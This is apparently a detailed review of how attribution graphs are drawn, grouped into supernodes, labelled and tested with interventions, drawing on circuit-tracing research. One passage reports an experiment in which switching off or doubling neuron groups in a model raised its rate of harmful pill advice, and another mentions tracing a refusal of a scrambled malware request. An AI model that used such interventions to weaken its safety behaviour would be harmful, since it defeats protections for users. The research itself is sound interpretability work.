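*Circuit Tracing* sets a node's height by its layer in the model. This shows where in the model something happens, but a long vertical gap can be a single step, because a feature in layer 1 may feed one in layer 15 directly. The height also marks only where a feature reads its input. In the acronym example from the first section, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through other features in layer 13 and above, far from their own position.

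Lindsey and colleagues instead set a node's height by the length of the longest path to it from the prompt's tokens. Every edge still points upwards, and a chain of reasoning is easier to follow because each step is higher than the last. But height no longer corresponds to layer. A late-layer feature whose only input is a token sits at the same height as a first-layer feature, so someone who reads the graph as a timeline would think they act at the same time.

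The longest path to a feature may also be weak. Suppose a feature gets 95% of its input directly from a token and the rest through a chain of six other features. It would sit seven steps above the token, among features that depend on much more intermediate processing. Pruning one weak edge from that chain before calculating heights could move the feature from the top of the graph to the bottom.

#### Merged error nodes

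Each error node belongs to one layer and one token position. The 18-layer test model has no MLP in its first layer, so it can have up to 17 error nodes for each token. Lindsey and colleagues merge all the error nodes for a token into one.

Merging the error nodes at each token into one removes a lot of clutter. But it makes it look as though a single cause is missing, when the errors may come from many layers. It also hides whether the transcoder failed early, perhaps because it didn't recognise a word, or late, after most of the processing. Readers who judge a graph by its number of error nodes will think it is more complete than it is. Making the merged node's size proportional to its influence would help.

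Deleting error nodes to tidy up a figure can remove evidence that the method failed. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalisation. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features.

#### Protected nodes

Lindsey and colleagues also tagged some nodes of interest so that pruning would keep them. This is useful when a feature is central to the explanation but falls just below the threshold. However, a tagged node may be in the graph only because the researchers found it interesting, in which case its presence isn't evidence that it has much influence. Readers who know the pruning rule will assume that every node passed it. Outlining or listing the tagged nodes would let readers tell them apart from the rest.

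### Interfaces and the conventions they set

Ameisen and colleagues released their interface under an open licence after removing some of the analysis tools they used internally. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making attribution graphs of publicly available models and a version on Neuronpedia that runs in a browser. By August 2025, Neuronpedia's users had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

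Hanna and colleagues, who built the library, describe an interface with four panes:

- The first contains the whole pruned graph and a control for filtering it further.
- The second lists the nodes with the strongest effects on the selected node, and those it affects most.
- The third has example texts that activate the selected feature, along with the output tokens it promotes or suppresses.
- The fourth is for the nodes that the user has pinned, which can be named and combined into supernodes.

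This layout keeps the authors' selection next to the larger graph it came from, so readers can check what the simplified diagram leaves out. The URL stores the pinned nodes, names and groups, so a link in a paper can open the graph as the authors arranged it. But the filter can only make the graph sparser, so readers can't use it to restore nodes that the authors pruned before creating the file.

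Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained user can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the whole picture within one or two hours. They warn that the interface takes time to learn, and they describe all their main results in simplified form for readers who don't use it. Most readers therefore get the explanation from the simplified diagrams, with the interactive graphs as supporting evidence.

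*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) later announced graphs that scroll sideways, so long prompts no longer have to fit the width of the screen. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced a second node shape. Circles still represent transcoder features, while triangles represent units that stand in for attention. Selecting a triangle lists the features that made it attend from one position to another, which the original graphs left out. So far, Neuronpedia supports these graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

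Draye and colleagues designed the CLT-Forge interface as a simpler alternative that is easier to adapt. Users can define clusters of features, draw edges between them and intervene on a whole cluster from the same screen. A published figure needs to distinguish the edges that users draw, which are hypotheses, from those that the software calculates.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitKIT, which draws circuits of attention heads, MLP layers and neurons instead of transcoder features. Colour shows a component's type, size shows its importance score, and an edge's opacity shows the edge's score. A slider hides edges below a chosen threshold. Size and opacity thus show the effect sizes missing from the indirect object identification figure. However, faint edges are easy to overlook,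 and a low score doesn't prove that a connection is unimportant.

CircuitKIT can also compare circuits side by side, which is easiest when each component has a fixed place. Seth and colleagues used a grid of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, with a strip for its 12 MLP layers, to compare six search methods on indirect object identification. One method's circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two measures of faithfulness, but the grid shows that 12 of its top 15 components were MLP layers and that none of the other three was among the 15 reference heads, which came from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Attribution graphs are harder to compare this way because different prompts activate different features, so the nodes have no fixed positions.

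## Grouping features into supernodes and naming the groups

Even a pruned attribution graph has too many features to explain one by one, so Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes and draw those instead, each with a short name. People who read only the simplified diagram must trust that the researchers chose sensible groups and accurate names.

### Three features in one box

In the acronym example from the first section, the 18-layer test model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues put the three "Digital" features in one box because only the initial D matters for this completion and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

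"Analytics" and "Group" also have boxes. Each word's box leads to features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A", where the underscore stands for another letter. From there, arrows lead to "say DAG" and the output. Two more boxes represent being inside an acronym and following an N at the start of one. "National" has little influence in the graph. The paper suggests that it may mainly affect which tokens attention heads attend to, which attribution graphs don't explain.

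### How researchers decide what belongs together

Depending on the prompt, Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar connections in the graph. They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. If one member raised the logit of "DAG" and another lowered it, a single arrow could not represent both effects.

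They call grouping features into supernodes "inherently somewhat subjective". They tried to automate it by clustering features based on what the features write into the model or how the features connect, but no method produced all the groups they needed for their explanations. They also didn't measure how coherent their groups are, and left readers to check this in the interactive version of each diagram.

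Researchers choose a grouping criterion based on which aspect of the features matters for the claim they want to make. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it makes the diagram weak evidence for the claim, because the researchers chose the boxes to express it. The evidence has to come from the underlying edges and from interventions.

### Calculating an arrow between two groups

An arrow between two boxes summarises all the edges between their members. For a source group S and a target group T, Ameisen and colleagues calculate its weight as

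edge from S to T = Σᵢ (eᵢ × Σⱼ A′ᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ eᵢ

The symbols are most naturally read as follows:

- *i* runs over the nodes in T, and *j* runs over the nodes in S.
- A′ᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge from node *j* to node *i*, as a share of all the input to *i*.
- eᵢ (called "frac_external" in the paper) is the share of node *i*'s input that comes from outside T.

Suppose "Digital" contains two features, s1 and s2, and "say D_" contains two features, t1 and t2. These invented numbers show where the two target features get their input:

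| Target | From s1 | From s2 | From t1 | From other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 |
| t2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

All of t1's input comes from outside its group, so its external share is 1. For t2 the share is 0.25, because the rest comes from t1. The weight of the arrow is therefore

(1 × (0.4 + 0.2) + 0.25 × (0 + 0)) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6 / 1.25 = 0.48

A plain average over the two targets would give 0.3. The formula gives t2 less weight because t2 mostly repeats t1's signal, so its lack of a direct connection to "Digital" is weak evidence about whether "Digital" drives the group.

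The formula sums over the source features but averages over the target features. If the researchers had drawn s1 and s2 as separate boxes, the diagram would have two arrows, with weights of 0.32 and 0.16. An arrow can therefore look strong because its source box contains many features, and readers can't tell from the arrow how much each feature contributes.

### Why one idea takes so many features

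Feature splitting is the main reason for so many similar features. *A is for Absorption* describes how a general feature such as "math" tends to split into narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry", when researchers train a sparse autoencoder with more features. Transcoders behave the same way, as the earlier test with "during" showed. Ameisen and colleagues found that the "during" features seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew.

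A larger transcoder reproduces more of the model's computation, but it also divides ideas more finely, so researchers have to do more grouping afterwards. The paper suggests solving this with a method that keeps general and specific features side by side instead of in a flat list.

A related problem is feature absorption, where a general feature does not activate on cases that a narrower feature covers. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. *A is for Absorption* attributes the problem to training for sparsity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time. When the "New York" feature is already active, leaving the general one off reduces the number of active features. A box named "US cities" might then contain the general feature on a prompt about Chicago but only the "New York" feature on a prompt about New York.

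Similar features also recur from layer to layer. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) called them "pass-through" features, because each closely resembles a feature in the next layer in activity and meaning. Researchers have to group these features unless a cross-layer transcoder merges them.

A language model may sometimes represent something as a continuous range, as InceptionV1 seems to do with curves, rather than as a natural set of separate features. The number of features then depends partly on how finely the transcoder divides that range, so a supernode that groups them could be closer to the model's own representation than any single feature in it.

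### What a box hides

Boxes of the same size can contain very different numbers of features. In the acronym diagram, "say D_" has six and "say _A" has only one. Ameisen and colleagues tested the groups by giving every feature in a group the opposite of its normal activation. Doing this to "say _A" hardly changed the output, but using −5 times the normal activation had a visible effect. They attribute the weak result partly to the group's size and partly to its indirect route to the output. Printing the number of features in each box would help, because without it a reader could wrongly conclude that the model relies less on the A than on the D.

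Some features in a box also have meanings that the box's name leaves out. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one box contains features for the name "Michael", the full name and other celebrities. It also contains features that respond to several unrelated things, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". The researchers include such features if they share something relevant to the prompt. The grouping is fine for explaining this answer, but anyone who treated the box as "the Michael Jordan features" and switched them off on other prompts could disrupt how the model handles business jargon.

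Details that are irrelevant on one prompt can matter on another. The three "Digital" features differ in the capitalisation and contexts they respond to, which doesn't matter for an acronym. If the task were to copy the word with its original capitalisation, the researchers might have to put them in separate boxes. Different prompts can also activate different members of the same category, so two diagrams can both have a "say during" box but share no features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises.

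### How a lookup feature passed for a sum

Features near the beginning and end of the model are the easiest to name. Many early features respond to one word or a few related words, and many late features promote particular next words. Features in the middle are more abstract, so researchers also look at which tokens they promote and which other features they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started with automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

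Human labels can still be wrong. For example, the researchers mistook a 6 + 9 feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to complete "calc: 36+59=" for a detector of sums ending in 5.

The example texts couldn't distinguish the two labels because 6 + 9 always gives a sum ending in 5. Telling the labels apart requires inputs that don't activate the feature, such as 22 + 13, and a collection of texts that activate a feature doesn't include those.

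The researchers then plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with one number on each axis. A feature for sums ending in 5 should be active on 1,000 of these sums, which form diagonal stripes. An idealised feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 is active on only 100 of them, which form a regular grid of dots. All 100 dots lie on the stripes, so any sample of the sums that activate this feature fits both labels. The full plot also shows the other 900 sums on the stripes, where this feature is inactive.

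The mistake matters because the two kinds of feature belong to different steps. Suppose one feature could detect every sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. If *p* is its total input relative to its activation threshold, then

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions, one from each number in each position. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The transcoder therefore needs an intermediate step, in which lookup features each recognise certain pairs of digits and then activate the features for their sum. Putting the 6 + 9 feature in a "sum ends in 5" box would hide that step.

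In the same task, Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling apart features that estimate a number's size with different degrees of precision. Some features misleadingly seemed to respond only to certain numbers because those numbers were common in the example texts. They suspect that some labels outside arithmetic, such as "harmful request", lump together features with specialised roles at different depths of the model. They describe this gap between labels and what features represent as a major source of error.

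### Three attempts to automate the work

Since those first diagrams, researchers have developed several ways to form and name groups automatically. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) revise a method, first published in November 2025, that sorts features by how they respond to a few extra prompts. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) cluster neurons by what activates them and how they affect the output. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model a description of each feature and ask it to form groups.

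| | Probe prompting | ADAG | Grouping by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Transcoder features | MLP neurons | Mainly transcoder features |
| Basis for grouping | Responses to about five prompts | Causes and effects across a set of prompts | Written descriptions |
| Method of grouping | Fixed thresholds | Clustering algorithm | Instructions to GPT-5 mini |
| Main comparisons | Random, most influential and hand-picked features | Other clustering algorithms, human descriptions | Hand-made and random groups |
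| Intervention | Swaps one or more concepts | Switches off or doubles one group | Switches off or doubles one group |

#### Probe prompting

To group features for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Birardi and Paulo first have a language model list the relevant concepts, such as Dallas, Texas and "capital". The model then writes probe sentences with a similar structure, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". They measure every feature's activity on each probe and use fixed rules to assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, detecting a broader concept, responding diffusely to a relationship, or promoting a word that comes next. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

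The probes can show that a feature's activity on the original prompt is misleading. One feature in layer 20 peaks on "is" in the original prompt, but across the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", and it responds most strongly just before "capital". The rules therefore name it "Say (capital)" rather than treating it as a detector for "is". Researchers can trace every such decision to a threshold, and changing any of the four main thresholds by 10% altered at most 1.5% of the labels. But the rules rely on a list of English function words, and they failed on a French prompt until the researchers added French ones.

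To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppress the groups for one entity and amplify the groups for another. For example, if they suppress the Indiana groups and amplify the Minnesota groups, a question about a city in Indiana should produce Minnesota's capital. The table shows how often the model, Gemma-2-2B, gave the intended new answer.

| Question | Pairs | Groups from probes | Random features | Most influential features |
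|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book featuring a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups did far better than the random features, which Birardi and Paulo drew from the same layers in the same numbers. But the percentages for the groups count a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of concepts worked, and the researchers also searched for a suitable strength. When they changed all three concepts at the default strength, about 31% of the capital swaps and fewer than 7% of the book swaps worked. The random features also had several tries, so the groups' advantage is real, but the high percentages measure success at the best setting.

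Human groups were available only for the Dallas graph. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups redirected 40 of the 49 other states to "Austin", and the human groups 38. When the researchers shuffled the names of the human groups, none of the swaps worked, so it matters which features go under which name. The human groups needed only four amplified features on average, against about 97 for the automatic ones, so they would be easier to check in a published diagram.

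#### Grouping neurons by causes and effects

Arora and colleagues work with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron and prompt, they calculate how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. They do this because example texts that highlight the words where a neuron is most active can miss causes far from those words. Outside the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain most neurons' activity well.

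To compare two neurons, the researchers measure how similar their causes are (*a*) and how similar their effects are (*b*), treating negative similarities as zero. They combine the two with a harmonic mean, 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), and average the result over all prompts where both neurons appear in the circuit. If two neurons have very similar causes (0.9) but different effects (0.1), the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons with opposite effects get a similarity of zero, which applies the earlier rule about effects of the same sign. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups, but the researchers still choose how many to form.

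On prompts about state capitals, this produced 64 groups in which practically no pair of neurons had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The groups were still not sharply separated. Their average silhouette score, which measures how much closer members are to their own group than to the nearest other group, was 0.19 out of a maximum of 1.

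A language model then describes each group's causes and effects, and another predicts the actual values from the description alone. Descriptions score higher when the predictions are closer. On eight hand-made groups, human and automated descriptions of causes scored about the same (0.78 and 0.77), while automated descriptions of effects scored higher than human ones (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favored the language model, though, because only the best of its 20 attempts counted.

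Arora and colleagues also intervened on whole groups. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off most groups individually had little effect.

A second experiment used a prompt that gets the model to give harmful advice about taking pills. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its normal responses, and changing these five groups altered the rate:

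| Automatic label | Neurons | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The groups clearly affect the model's behaviour, but some of the labels are misleading. Removing "pills safety redirect" makes harmful advice much more common, as its name suggests. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminates harmful advice, which is the opposite of what its name suggests. Arora and colleagues think that the "urgent medication reminders" group is responsible for following instructions in general. A reader who chose which groups to switch off by their labels alone could easily make the model less safe.

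#### Letting a language model form the groups

Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini for the whole process. It first describes each feature of a Gemma-2-2B graph from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then forms groups in three steps:

1. It proposes and names groups for the 50 most influential features.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, or leaves them out if they don't fit.
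3. It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

The instructions are to keep features that represent a concept separate from features that promote the corresponding word, and to ignore most grammatical patterns. The grouping costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585.

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model was given a description of a group and had to pick, from ten feature descriptions, the one that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activate the group's features.

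| Groups | Finds the member | Finds the texts | Average group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The automatic groups did much better on the first test, but that test favours them. GPT-5 mini formed the groups from the same kind of descriptions that the judge then had to match. The wrong options also came from features left out of every group, and people grouped only about 34 features per graph, so some of the features they left out may have fitted one of their groups. On the second test, which uses example texts, the human and automatic groups were practically equal.

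The researchers also wrote 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the unstated middle step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini formed a group for the right state or country in 97 graphs. It missed relevant features in two others, and the last graph had no relevant features. Switching off the state or country group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely. Both effects also appeared on questions that the model had got wrong.

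Automatic grouping also makes it practical to search for interesting graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, used another language model to select ten for human review, and found two worth presenting. In one, the model continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph has several groups for rivers even though the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

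The method worked much less well on arithmetic. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to visible tokens, such as a digit or the plus sign, or to producing a number. Yet when the researchers ran the same two tests on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% and 70%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a group can be coherent without revealing anything about the mechanism. GPT-5 mini receives only descriptions based on example texts, which misled the human researchers about 6 + 9. It isn't given a feature's layer, position or connections, any of which could help distinguish a lookup step from a sum.

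### Does a group act as a unit?

All three methods include interventions on groups, which provide stronger evidence than a coherence score. But intervening on a whole group can't show that its members work together. If one feature in a group of five accounts for the group's entire effect on the output, switching off the group has the same result as switching off that feature alone, and the result doesn't show that the other four are irrelevant.

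Birardi and Paulo came closest to testing whether grouped features act together, in an experiment on the founder questions. Their groups for Facebook contained 67 features. Amplifying only the one, three, five or ten most influential features never produced "Mark Zuckerberg", however strong the amplification, while amplifying all 67 sometimes did. The answer evidently depends on more than a few dominant features. But the 67 came from several groups, and the researchers tested no number between ten and 67, so the experiment doesn't show that the features in any single group act together.

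A stricter test would check whether a supernode's members can replace one another, much as Haklay and colleagues proposed for attention heads. In the acronym example, researchers could switch off one "Digital" feature and strengthen the other two until "say D_" is as active as before. If the three features act as a unit on this prompt, the later groups and the probability of "DAG" should hardly change. A simpler step would be to publish the effect of each member next to the effect of the whole supernode, so readers can see whether one feature accounts for most of the effect.

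## Writing the prose walkthrough and reporting the interventions

Once researchers have grouped and named the features, they explain the diagram in words and report the experiments that test it. A short explanation can claim more than the graph supports. This happened when Lindsey and colleagues explained, at several levels of detail, how the model answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

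### One answer at several levels of detail

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could take a shortcut, for instance if it had memorised a similar sentence during training.

The interactive attribution graph is the most detailed version. Readers can open individual features and see, for example, that one of the "Texas" features responds to the state's law and government, and one of the "say Austin" features responds to landmarks in central Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also found a feature that makes "Austin" *less* likely. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

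The simplified diagram replaces all this with six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The text below it lists the main paths:

- The Dallas features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the Texas features.
- The "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features.
- The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features.
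- A "shortcut" edge runs straight from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features.

The diagram's caption mentions only the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The summary in the paper's introduction also describes two-step reasoning without mentioning the shortcut. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an article for the general public, goes further and says that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response".

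| Version | Smallest unit | Route through Texas | Direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive graph | Feature | Included | Included |
| List of paths | Group | Included | Included |
| Diagram caption | Place | Included | Left out |
| Summary in the paper's introduction | Place | Included | Left out |
| Public article | Fact | Included | Left out, and memorisation denied |

Leaving out the shortcut makes the explanation incomplete, and "rather than" adds a claim that the evidence doesn't support. The graph shows a Texas step, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use memorised associations. The direct edge shows that the Dallas features influence the "say Austin" features without going through another feature, perhaps because the two cities often appear together in text, but this doesn't prove that the model memorised the answer.

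An accurate summary can still fit in one sentence, such as "The model gets from Dallas to Austin partly by way of Texas and partly by a more direct link." Neither this sentence nor the paper's list of paths gives the strength of each route.

### How to read an intervention figure

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its claims by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They drew each result on top of the simplified diagram:

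- A multiplier next to a group shows how the researchers changed it. For example, "−2×" means that they set every feature in the group to minus two times its normal activity.
- A percentage next to another group shows how much of its normal activity remains.
- A list beside the diagram gives the likeliest next tokens and their probabilities.

Suppressing the Dallas group reduced the activity of the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital". The model then named the capitals of other states, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Suppressing the "capital" group made "say a capital" and "say Austin" less active but left "Texas" almost unchanged. These results are consistent with the model working out the state and the need for a capital separately.

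The format makes it easy to compare the predictions (the arrows) with the results (the percentages). But each percentage covers a whole group, so 50% could mean that every feature has half its normal activity or that half of the features have switched off. The baseline can also differ between figures. In the figures for the poem discussed below, 100% means the group's *maximum* normal activity.

The percentages in the paper's first intervention figure are made up and only illustrate the format. A note in the figure explains this, so anyone who reuses the image should keep the note.

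#### Swapping Texas for California

If the model uses a Texas step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. To find California features, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features. The model answered "Sacramento".

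Lindsey and colleagues repeated this with four other places, each time setting the Texas group to −2×:

| Inserted group | City in the second prompt | Strength | New top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

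These swaps are stronger evidence than suppression alone. Almost any damage to a model can make it stop giving the right answer, but the swaps produced the specific new answer that the graph predicted. The model also answered "Sacramento" rather than "California", so the inserted features seem to work together with the features that call for a capital.

The three places that aren't US states needed an intervention four times as strong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into a circuit set up for a state. The paper prints the multiplier in the figure, as it should, because an intervention that strong may also have effects that the features never have in ordinary use.

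The swaps reveal little about the shortcut. The Dallas features stayed active throughout and didn't prevent the new answers, but setting the Texas features to −2× also suppressed "Austin". To estimate how much the shortcut contributes, researchers could block only the edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

### What the interventions can confirm

Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. They also tried to choose which cases to study before running the experiments. Both precautions make a successful test more convincing, but some of the percentages in the figures were almost certain to come out as they did.

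#### Effects that the method guarantees

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so researchers have to decide where an intervention ends. Ameisen and colleagues change the feature's contribution in every layer up to a chosen intervention layer. They calculate the altered MLP outputs for these layers in advance and hold them fixed, then let the later layers respond normally. They also keep the attention patterns from the original run, so the tests, like the graphs, miss any effect that works by changing attention.

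Up to the intervention layer, one feature's direct effect on another is the edge between them in the graph. Suppose we test an invented chain of features, A → B → C → output. At the intervention layer, B normally reads an input of 3 from A and 1 from elsewhere.

| A's activity | Input from A | Total input to B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 4 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 1 |
| Set to −2× | −6 | −5 |

At −2×, B switches off, and the figure would show it at 0%. This result follows from the numbers used to draw the arrow from A to B, so it doesn't confirm that arrow. Only the results for C and the output are informative, because the arrow from B to C might exist only in the replacement model, or other parts of the original model might compensate for the loss of B.

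Printing the guaranteed percentages in grey would show readers which results to ignore. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's actual output the most important evidence because they are easy to interpret and aren't guaranteed in the same way.

Some output tests fail. In one case, judging by the graph, activating an "unknown names" feature should have made the model refuse to answer, but it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues report this in their limitations and call such failures uncommon.

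Other results are hard to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Reporting only the first result would have been misleading, but Ameisen and colleagues reported both and warned against reading much into them.

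#### Choosing the layer and the strength

Ameisen and colleagues typically tried ending the intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The choice matters because an intervention that ends too early misses much of what the feature writes, and one that ends too late holds fixed the intermediate features through which the effect should travel.

Researchers can use the graph to predict which end layer will give the largest effect. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features work mainly through features in layer 13 and above, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and then shrink. They plotted the effect for every end layer. Such a plot is better than reporting only the largest effect, because the largest of many measurements tends to be an exaggeration, and because the shape of the curve also tests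 the graph.

Choosing the strength of an intervention is a similar problem. Setting a feature to zero removes it, but Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative values to change the output noticeably. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the features do what the graph suggests.

A transcoder feature is never negative in ordinary use, however, so multiplying it by −2 does more than remove it. In the invented chain, setting A to zero leaves B with a quarter of its input, while multiplying A by −2 turns B off. An experiment with negative values can show that a group can change the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on that group. Reporting the effect at zero alongside the effect at the negative value would give readers both.

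#### Agreement across the whole graph

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts. They set every feature in each graph to zero, measured how the features downstream of it changed, and compared these changes with the graph's influence values for each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs in the same order.

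This result is encouraging because the test covered all features and didn't use negative values. But a rank correlation doesn't compare the sizes of the effects, and this one also ignored their signs. Each intervention covered only the feature's own layer and the next two. Some of the agreement may also come from the direct effects that the method guarantees.

Another test applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew with each layer after that, gradually in direction, while the size of the effects in the replacement model could become badly wrong.

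Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their predictions of an intervention's effects are reasonably good a few layers later and much worse many layers later. In a walkthrough, a claim about two features in nearby layers is therefore safer than one about a long chain. Readers can't see this difference in a diagram that draws every arrow the same way, so a long chain needs its own output tests.

### Choosing which cases to publish

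Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. All the published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers call these cases a biased sample. The method tends to fail on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, on obscure names, and when the answer copies an earlier word. It is also poorly suited to explaining why a model doesn't do something. A paper that shows only successes could lead readers to think that most of a model's answers break down into a few readable steps.

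"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" defends its cases as "existence proofs". One well-tested example is enough to show that a mechanism occurs, even if the model doesn't use it on other prompts. The Dallas case can therefore count against the view that language models only ever recall memorised answers, but it can't show how often they reason in two steps.

This defence works if the wording stays modest and the example is right. Choosing the most satisfying graphs could favour neat explanations over accurate ones. The interventions reduce this risk, because Lindsey and colleagues ran these tests after choosing the cases, and the tests could have failed.

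#### Leaving out the "boring" parts

Researchers also leave out "boring" parts of individual cases. In arithmetic graphs, these include features that promote numbers in general, which don't explain why the model outputs a particular number.

Because of these omissions, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their simplified diagrams. A score would still help readers, even though a low one wouldn't mean that the diagram had failed. Lindsey and colleagues published such measurements for a figure about features that work in several languages. Depending on the prompt and language, the features shown made up 0.8% to 2.6% of all nodes, and 10% to 58% of the paths went through them. The caption of the Dallas diagram could include similar percentages.

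A rule for what counts as boring would also help. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing related prompts and excluding the features that appear in all of them. For the Dallas diagram, researchers could ask the same question about many cities. This would exclude the boring features, but also the features for "capital", which are part of the explanation, so authors would still have to check the result.

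### When a model "plans" a rhyme

Writers can also claim too much through their choice of verbs. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line freely and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

In the graph for "rabbit", features for the sound of "it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. A separate graph for the word "like" showed that the "rabbit" features also promoted comparisons, which help the line lead up to "rabbit".

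Several interventions supported this explanation:

- When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".
- When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", 73% of 500 sampled lines ended in "green".
- Steering towards "green" worked only at the line break, and had no effect at other tokens.
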